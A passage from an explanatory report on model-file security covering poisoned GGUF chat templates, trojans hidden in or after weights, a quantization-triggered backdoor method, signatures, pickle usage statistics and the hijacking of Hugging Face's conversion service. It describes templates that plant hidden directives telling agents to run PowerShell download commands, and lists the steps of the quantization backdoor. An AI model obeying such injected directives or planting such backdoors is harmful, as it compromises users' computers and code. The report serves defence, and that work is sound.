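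An allowlist of reviewed templates looks more practical. In April 2026 the Hub had over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. People could review that many short programs, and software could warn users about any template not on the list. In the meantime, users can have llama.cpp use a template they have checked instead of the embedded one. They should inspect the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

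### Malware after the last tensor

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories were GGUF, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

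An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Both were "uncensored" versions, modified to refuse fewer requests. Their templates were harmless at first, but each file had a Windows remote access trojan after its last tensor. On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden system message that instructed the model to begin every answer with a one-line command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If the user ran the command, it found the model file on disk, extracted the trojan and started it.

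*Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes two model files containing a trojan that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. The trojan took up 11.47 MB, but the models still worked normally because llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of a file that the header points to. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that scanners look for. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file, according to the report.

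The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model that contained no trojan. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive telling any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has publicly established what it did.

Loading these files did not run any malicious code. The Mir2k attack needed a person to run the command, and the timdedid attack needed a model that followed the directive and an agent with permission to run commands. The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads, as Düzgün acknowledges in the text. The Mir2k models account for 1,946 of them, according to ThreatRoundup's figures. Anyone who downloaded those models before 26 November got the trojan without the template that prompted users to run it. The number of infected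 computers is unknown.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama that day.

A safetensors loader would have rejected the Mir2k files, because it allows no bytes after the last tensor. A GGUF loader already calculates where the last tensor ends, so it could make a similar check and warn about anything beyond normal padding.

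Safetensors does not protect against poisoned templates. Models in this format usually keep the template beside the weights, in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, and the software that prepares the conversation runs it just as it would run a template from a GGUF file. A separate text file is easier to inspect than a string inside a large GGUF file, but that helps only if the user checks it.

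### Malware inside the weights

An attacker can also hide a program without adding any bytes. *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper that Düzgün cites as an early example, hid malware in the low-order bits of a model's weights. Changing the last 8 bits of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number alters its value by at most about 0.003%.

Hiding an 11.47 MB trojan at one byte per weight would take about 11.5 million weights, or just over 1% of a model with a billion weights. A safetensors loader would accept the file, because every byte would still belong to a legitimate tensor.

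An attacker who hides a program in a model's weights still needs a second step to extract and run it, such as Mir2k's PowerShell command. Converting the model to a four-bit format would normally destroy the program by discarding the low-order bits that store it.

### Bad behaviour that appears after quantization

The weights determine how a model behaves, so an attacker can also do harm by training it to behave badly. The harm then comes from the model's answers, while the computer runs only its owner's software. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) created models that behaved well at full precision but badly after conversion to GGUF.

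The attack exploits rounding. Suppose a GGUF block stores each weight as a whole number Q from 0 to 15, and the software recovers the weight as 0.1 × Q − 0.8. A weight of 0.26 becomes Q = 11, which the software reads as 0.30. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 11, so the attacker can adjust the full-precision weight within this range without changing the quantized model.

Real GGUF conversion is harder to predict. The popular k-quant types divide weights into blocks of 16 or 32 and optimise the rounding rule for each block, so a change to one weight can affect how its neighbours round. The team couldn't calculate exact safe ranges, so it used narrower ones that usually work:

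1. Train the model to misbehave.
2. Quantize it, and record the range between each weight's original value and its rounded value. In the example, this is 0.26 to 0.30.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, keeping every weight inside its range and freezing those that most affect the rounding rules.
4. Publish the full-precision model.

When someone else converts the published model to GGUF, even honestly, most weights round to the same values as in step 2 and the bad behaviour returns. To make one model work with nine GGUF types at once, the team widened some of the ranges so that they overlapped.

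The table gives the results for such a model, based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, across nine GGUF types | Largest gap from full precision, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3–44.4% | 88.7 |
| Mentions McDonald's in an answer | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% | 85.0 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% | 30.1 |

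The 88.7-point gap exists partly because the attacked model wrote safer code than the original before quantization. Compared with the original, the share of secure code still fell by up to 60.2 points. The perfect score at full precision also helps the attacker by making the model look like a good choice for programming.

Testing the quantized file would reveal these behaviours, since they don't depend on a secret phrase. Another defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantization, which moves many of them out of the attacker's ranges. The right amount varies between models. The amount that worked best for Qwen2.5 3B was ten times what Llama 3.1 8B needed and noticeably reduced Llama's performance.

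A parser can't detect this attack, because the files before and after conversion contain only valid numbers.

### What hashes and signatures can establish

A hash is a short value computed from all the bytes in a file, so changing the file almost certainly changes its hash. KIberblick recommends recording the hash of a reviewed model, along with the repository's commit, and distributing exactly that version within a team. A team that did this with a Mir2k model on 25 November would have avoided the new template the next day, but still had the trojan on its computers.

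Hashes can also help identify known malicious files. KIberblick used a hash to confirm that the model on Ollama was identical to a malicious file from the Hub, without downloading the Ollama copy. This works only for exact copies, since an attacker can change a single byte to get a new hash.

A hash is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source. If a user copies it from the download page, an attacker who has taken over the page can replace both the model and the hash. A digital signature addresses this problem because the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the file hasn't changed. The user still needs a reliable way to find out whose key it is. The signature should also cover the templates, configuration and any Python files, because an attacker could otherwise replace them.

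GGUF files generally circulate without signatures or records of how they were made, as Fogel and colleagues point out. Model developers usually publish full-precision weights, and other people convert them to GGUF. Conversion produces a different file, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever converts the model would have to sign the new file and provide a record of the original and the software used. Standards for such records, such as SLSA, already exist for ordinary software.

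A signature can show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Mir2k could have signed its models, and the signatures would have been valid. In the quantization attack, the original publisher's signature, the conversion record and the converter's signature could all be genuine, and the model would still write insecure code.

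## How widely are weights-only formats used, and what happens to the old pickle files?

Poisoned templates and weights are a risk in every format, but the weakness specific to pickle matters only where people still load pickle files. Safetensors and GGUF have not displaced pickle, and almost half of the popular repositories on the Hugging Face Hub still contained pickle files in March 2025. Published figures for the old formats' share range from about a fifth to well over half, mainly because researchers counted different things.

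| Date | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 22,834 model files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories | 59% in formats other than safetensors | Casey and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | Pickle in 44.9%, pickle alone in 21% | Kellas and colleagues |
| April 2026 | GGUF files on the Hub | Over 1.8 million | Fogel and colleagues |
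| November 2026 | All 3,273,389 public model repositories | GGUF in 6.9% | Faisal |

### Files, repositories and downloads

For the 2024 count, Casey and colleagues worked out each file's format from its contents. They found 9,368 safetensors files and classed the other 13,466 as unsafe.

That label is too broad, because it covers 2,357 NumPy files and 1,919 ONNX files. To demonstrate an attack on ONNX, the team put Python code in a model's metadata and had the loading program run it with `exec`. A real attacker would have to persuade the victim to run the metadata the same way. Safetensors would fail this test too, since its metadata field can hold the same text. If NumPy and ONNX files are not counted as unsafe, the unsafe share falls from 59% to 40%. Pickle files, including PyTorch's, number 8,609, or 38%.

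The team gives a 2% margin of error, but that figure assumes a random sample, and these were the most popular repositories. Counting files also gives more weight to repositories with many files. GGUF is an extreme case, with roughly eight files per repository, because uploaders often offer the same model at several levels of precision.

Kellas and colleagues counted each repository once, however many files it had. They measured on ten dates over about two years, ending in March 2025, and inferred formats from file extensions. A repository with one pickle file and twenty safetensors files counts as containing pickle, which helps explain why their figure of 44.9% is higher than the 38% for files. Of the 100 most downloaded repositories, 29 were pickle-only. They also mention 4,553 pickle-only repositories. That would be 27% of the March 2025 total, not 21%, unless the count includes repositories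 from earlier dates.

Download figures make pickle look even more common, but the Hub counts repository downloads and doesn't record which weight file someone opened. Repositories containing pickle had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, including 1.7 billion from repositories that also had safetensors. If a repository has both `model.safetensors` and `pytorch_model.bin`, a current version of Hugging Face's transformers library normally loads the first and ignores the second, but the download still counts towards the 2.1 billion.

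The 400 million monthly downloads from pickle-only repositories are therefore a better guide to how often people load pickles. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because older programs that request the .bin file by name still download it.

Pickle downloads rose during the study, but the number of repositories that passed the 1,000-download threshold also grew, from 2,296 to 16,661. Pickle downloads could therefore have risen even if pickle's share fell.

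The GGUF figure for November 2026 comes from the scan that found the Mir2k malware. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. The 6.9% is a share of everything on the Hub, including abandoned experiments and empty repositories, so it can't be compared with Kellas and colleagues' figures for popular models. The growth of GGUF doesn't remove many pickle files, because a GGUF repository is usually a converted copy and the original stays in place.

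### How older models got their safetensors files

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to models that were already on the Hub when safetensors came out. It covers 4,889 commits that touched model files in 1,032 repositories that dated from before September 2022 and had changed in 2024.

Only 418 of those commits, or 9%, added a safetensors file. The first three came six days after the format's release, from a developer who had worked on safetensors and belonged to the organisations that owned the two repositories involved. Of the 418 commits, 95.7% were made when repository owners accepted changes proposed by Hugging Face's automated conversion tool. A user gives the tool the name of a repository, and it converts the PyTorch file and opens a pull request proposing the change, which the owner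 can accept or ignore.

Most commits that added safetensors in other ways date from after November 2023, probably because version 4.35 of Transformers began saving models as safetensors by default that month. Developers who updated the library started producing safetensors files even if they had never thought about file formats.

Of the repositories that used the tool, 394 (98.7%) kept the old PyTorch file, so about 399 had converted, fewer than four in ten of the sample. That share may be too high for old repositories in general, because the study included only repositories modified in 2024. Accepting a conversion request counts as a modification, so some repositories qualified because they had converted.

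The team also collected 43,596 of the tool's requests across 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of them, and 83.5% were still open. This acceptance rate is compatible with the 95.7% figure, which describes where the safetensors files in old repositories came from, not how often owners accepted requests. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Casey and colleagues take the open requests as a sign that developers may not trust the format or the tool. Some surely don't, but anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, so many owners received unsolicited requests. Some had probably stopped maintaining their models, so we can't tell from an unanswered request whether the owner distrusted the conversion or never looked at it.

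Developers' comments give better evidence of their reasons, but only 27 requests had at least two comments from people. The main concern was whether the converted file worked. Some developers reported corrupted files, crashes on loading or worse results, and one got the original model's output instead of the refined version's. Another developer cared less about security and preferred safetensors mainly because the files loaded faster in a web interface.

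The team also analysed 418 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Developers often compared the safety of safetensors and pickle, but many just wanted to know how to load the new files. One project had turned off saving in safetensors because its model didn't support the format.

The researchers infer from the complaints about worse results that saving a model as safetensors may sometimes damage its weights. The code around the format seems a more likely cause than the format itself, which stores the same numbers as plain bytes. For instance, a loader that fails to reconnect a tensor shared by two layers may fill one of them with random numbers. The study didn't test either explanation. Either way, keeping the old file is a reasonable precaution for a developer whose converted model gives bad answers.

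### Default format and new owner

In April 2026 Hugging Face called safetensors the default format for distributing models on the Hub. A default applies to new files unless their creators choose another format, and it does not change the files already there.

On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face announced that safetensors had joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) has the same date, but the project's page on the PyTorch site dates the contribution to March.

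The Linux Foundation now holds the format's trademark and code repository. Two Hugging Face developers still lead the daily work and sit on the technical steering committee, but people from other companies can become maintainers through a published procedure. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face, and the purchase makes the format's separation from the company more important. NVIDIA would own the Hub and employ the two lead developers, but it would not own the format's name or repository.

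PyTorch has gradually added support for the safetensors format. In 2025, PyTorch 2.8 added it to distributed checkpointing, which saves the state of a model spread over many processors. Version 2.13 was out by early July 2026. According to PyTorch, its ordinary load function, `torch.load`, can open a safetensors file directly and recognises the format automatically. Users previously had to install a separate library. The developers mark the feature "API Unstable", so its details may change.

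According to PyTorch's documentation, dated May 2026, `torch.save` uses pickle by default, and the announcement of version 2.13 doesn't mention a change. A researcher who trains a model in plain PyTorch and saves it in the standard way therefore still creates a pickle. Hugging Face said in April that it was working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors to save models within PyTorch itself. Making safetensors the default for saving would reduce the number of new pickles more than support for reading it would, because the change would reach people who don't use Hugging Face's libraries.

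`torch.load` accepts both safetensors and pickle files, so a program that calls it may still interpret a pickle. Its native support for safetensors is therefore more a convenience than a security measure. A program that must never interpret a pickle should use a loader that accepts only safetensors.

### Converting a pickle means opening it

A converter has to do the following:

1. Load the PyTorch file, which means interpreting the pickle inside.
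2. Take out the named tensors and deal with any that share data.
3. Write the tensors to a safetensors file.
4. Load the new file and check that its tensors match the originals.

A malicious pickle file can run harmful code when someone opens it to convert it to safetensors. People who then load the safetensors file don't have to interpret the pickle, so the person converting it takes the risk instead of everyone who downloads the model. This is a good trade if that person uses an up-to-date restricted unpickler on an isolated machine, but a bad one if the machine can change other people's models.

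After the 2023 audit raised this risk, Hugging Face added a warning to its conversion script. A developer running the script by hand could read the warning and stop, but the Hub's public conversion service used the same script with nobody there to read the warning.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, describes how an attacker could exploit this. The researchers added code to the pickle of an ordinary image model and submitted the model to the service. The service loaded the file with `torch.load`, which was unrestricted by default at the time, and ran their code.

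The converter rejected a new file if its size differed from the original's by more than 1%, and the extra code made the difference too large. But the converter ran this check after loading the original file, when the researchers' code was already running inside the converter and could turn the check off. The service then opened a pull request as usual.

More seriously, the machine also held the access token for SFconvertbot, the official account that opened the pull requests. The researchers left the token alone, but they confirmed that their code could contact an outside server. An attacker could have sent the token to their own server and used it to propose changes to any repository on the Hub under a trusted name.

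HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and found that injected code stayed active after a user reloaded the page. If the real service behaved the same way, one malicious upload could have altered every model that other people submitted afterwards and stolen the tokens of users converting private repositories. The researchers did not try this on the real service.

A hijacked converter could produce a valid safetensors file that couldn't run code but contained a different model, or one with a hidden behaviour trained in by the attacker. An owner can't spot that in the proposed change, which is a large block of numbers. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Google had accepted a conversion of one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign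 that anyone had tampered with that model.

The researchers told Hugging Face before publishing, so that it could shut the service down or add safeguards. People were still using the service the following month, when Casey and colleagues recorded a peak of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024. They suggest the peak occurred because Hugging Face had just released a version of the tool that dealt with HiddenLayer's findings, but they had no concrete evidence for this and give no details of a fix.

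The change of default in PyTorch 2.6 should stop the original attack on any converter that keeps PyTorch up to date and loads files with the default settings, because the restricted unpickler would block the call that ran HiddenLayer's code. But the unpickler has had serious flaws, so a conversion service shouldn't rely on it alone. HiddenLayer argues that even a sandboxed service should not let strangers' code run in the same application that does the important work. A sound design would load each pickle in a separate, disposable process with no network access and no token. A second program, which receives only the finished tensors, would create the pull request.

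Owners who want a safetensors version of their own model can avoid the service. They usually have the original weights and the code that created them, so they can save the model again in the new format without trusting anyone else's pickle file.

### The pickles left behind

The Hub's conversion tool adds a safetensors file without deleting the old pickle, so nearly all the converted repositories in the 2025 study still had both. The leftover pickle does no harm to people whose software loads the safetensors file. But testing the safetensors file doesn't check the pickle, which may contain a different model. An owner who retrains a model may update only one of the files. An attacker who takes over an account could replace the pickle and leave the safetensors file untouched, which would affect only users with older software and might go unnoticed for longer.

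Some loaders also fall back to pickle when no safer format is available. Transformers normally looks for a safetensors file first and loads a PyTorch file if it doesn't find one. This fallback keeps thousands of old models usable. It also lets whoever controls the repository decide which format the user gets, because uploading only a pickle file triggers the fallback and the user types the same command either way. Setting `use_safetensors=True` turns the fallback off, so Transformers stops with an error when there is no safetensors file.

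Deleting the pickle is a better solution for a model that has a tested safetensors version. The Hub stores repositories in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so people who need the old file can still request the commit that contained it. However, old programs that request the .bin file by name and always take the latest version would stop working until someone updated them. Many owners seem to prefer leaving the file in place, which requires no work from them.

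Other old pickle files are harder to handle because they contain more than tensors. For a file that holds a whole PyTorch model object, PyTorch's documentation recommends loading with `weights_only=False`, which runs the pickle without restriction. This is often the only easy way to open such a file, and it is acceptable for someone's own work but unsafe for a file from a stranger, as PyTorch's error message warns. A user who has to open a stranger's file can reduce the risk by loading it once, in isolation, and saving the weights separately.

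Organisations can find out which of their programs still depend on unrestricted pickles by setting PyTorch's `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` environment variable. It imposes the restricted unpickler on every call to `torch.load`, even where a library has turned it off. Models that then fail to load are the ones to convert or replace. A second variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, removes the protection wherever a program hasn't explicitly set the option. An administrator who uses it to get one old model working also removes the protection from every other program in the same environment that relies on the default.

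### Where pickle persists

Kellas and colleagues found over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel that were available only as pickle files. They attribute pickle's continued use to developers' familiarity with PyTorch and the difficulty of converting models between formats, and they expect pickle to remain a risk on the Hub for the next few years. Their figures date from March 2025, before PyTorch could read safetensors by itself, so pickle's share may have fallen since.

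Pickle lasts longest in fields where a library saves its own Python objects along with the weights, as with Flair's text-analysis models and YOLO's image-recognition models. Converting such a model means changing the library as well as the file, because the library has to recreate the objects that the pickle used to supply. One developer can make this change for everyone who uses the library, which is easier than users making it themselves.

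People also commonly save scikit-learn models with Joblib or plain pickle, and much of what these models contain isn't neural network weights. Hub statistics probably miss most of them. The 2024 study by Casey and colleagues found only seven Joblib files among the 22,834 files in popular repositories. A company that trains a small model on its own customer records has little reason to publish it, and the file may stay on an internal server for years.

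People will also keep saving training checkpoints as pickles, because checkpoints often hold more than tensors. Casey and colleagues give this and compatibility with older software as reasons why safetensors can't replace every other format. Most checkpoints never leave the machine or cluster that created them, where pickle's weakness matters much less. The danger comes when somebody uploads one as a finished model. Exporting only the tensors at that point would protect the people who download the model, and the owner could keep the full checkpoint for further training.
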